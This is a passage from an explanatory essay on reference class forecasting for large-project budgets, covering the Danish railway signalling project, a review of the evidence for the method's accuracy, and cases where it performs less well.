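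Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that follows projects after they receive an uplift, to find out what happens to the extra money. They particularly worry about political compromises, such as a ministry agreeing to an uplift of only 20 percent when the data indicate that 68 percent is needed. The smaller uplift may be too little to cover the likely overrun but enough to encourage people to ask for extra features. They suggest that classroom experiments could be a start, since real projects are hard to study.

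### The Danish railway signals

In January 2009, Denmark's parliament granted Rail Net Denmark, the organisation that runs the country's railways, 23.6 billion kroner to replace all of the country's signalling systems. Rail Net Denmark had used reference class forecasting to set the budget. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, followed the project over several years and concluded that the method had not produced an accurate estimate.

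The project went according to plan at first. In November 2015, Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was proving harder than expected, and the chief executive, the finance chief and the project's director resigned soon afterwards. The organisation still promised to finish on time and within budget. But over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and do less than planned.

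Spending a reserve that was part of the budget is not an overrun. A researcher who recorded only the cost might therefore count the project as a success for the method, although Denmark was getting fewer improvements, and much later. This is a serious weakness in any test that looks only at cost, because an organisation can often stay within its budget by cutting the scope, and a larger uplift would not reveal the cuts.

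Themsen explains the failure with actor–network theory, which treats an estimate as the product of a network of people and things. He argues that a forecasting procedure cannot remove the bias, because everyone who helps to produce an estimate brings some bias to it and there would be no estimate without their judgments.

This criticism is partly right. Somebody still has to decide what the base estimate covers, how much risk is acceptable and which past projects are similar, and the choice of similar projects mattered a great deal in the Swiss nuclear waste forecast. But a forecast that depends on biased judgments can still be more accurate than one that ignores past projects.

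A single project also can't show that the method is inaccurate. If budgets are set to have an 80 percent chance of being enough, one project in five should still exceed its budget. The Danish case does show that a government can adopt the method and still get a badly troubled project. That project may have needed better preparation or management more than a better budget.

### How much evidence there is

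Cantarelli and colleagues found 61 relevant papers published up to 2025 and summarise 29 of them in a table. Only two of the 29 have Flyvbjerg or Lovallo, the method's best-known living developers, among their authors, so the evidence is more independent than one might expect. However, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected much of the data behind the uplifts that governments use. Flyvbjerg and Lovallo also review the evidence for the method's accuracy in *Governing Large Projects* (2023), written with Matteo Cristofaro.

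The reviewers come from both sides of the dispute about overruns. Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg, while her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has published with Flyvbjerg's critics Ika and Love. The reviewers conclude that substantial evidence supports the method's accuracy, but also that "the 'jury' may still be out" on how well it works.

The number of papers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Three of the 29 are by Bayram and Al-Jibouri and use Turkish public buildings, and another three are by Vanhoucke and his colleagues in Belgium. Several others propose a new version of the method and try it on invented data or a single project. The tests also measure error in different ways, so their results are hard to combine. A 2017 review by Prater, Kirytopoulos and Ma found no experimental and statistically validated research on the method outside engineering.

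The method has done less well in several situations:

- **The existing estimates are already good.** Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no pressing reason for the road administration to change its methods.
- **There are few similar projects.** Walczak and Majchrzak found that the method suited a chemical company's large groups of uniform projects, but not its smaller and more varied ones.
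- **The owner wants only moderate certainty.** In a study of the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear power plants, traditional estimates sometimes did better at moderate levels of confidence, while the method tended to do better at higher ones.
- **A richer model is available.** For oil and gas projects, Natarajan found that machine-learning models trained on reference class data forecast much better than the reference class alone.

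Finding enough similar projects is probably the most common obstacle to reference class forecasting. Cantarelli and colleagues cite Baerenbold's *Reducing risks in megaprojects* (2023), among other sources, on this point. *Reducing risks in megaprojects* reviews the research for practitioners and presents the method as a potential remedy for optimism and deliberate understatement.

Engineers are applying reference class forecasting to projects that have no direct predecessors. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how planners of fusion power plants, which don't exist yet, use a mixed reference class of ordinary nuclear plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. Space missions and railways overrun by very different amounts, so the forecast depends heavily on how many of each the planners include, and they can't check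 that choice until someone has built a plant.
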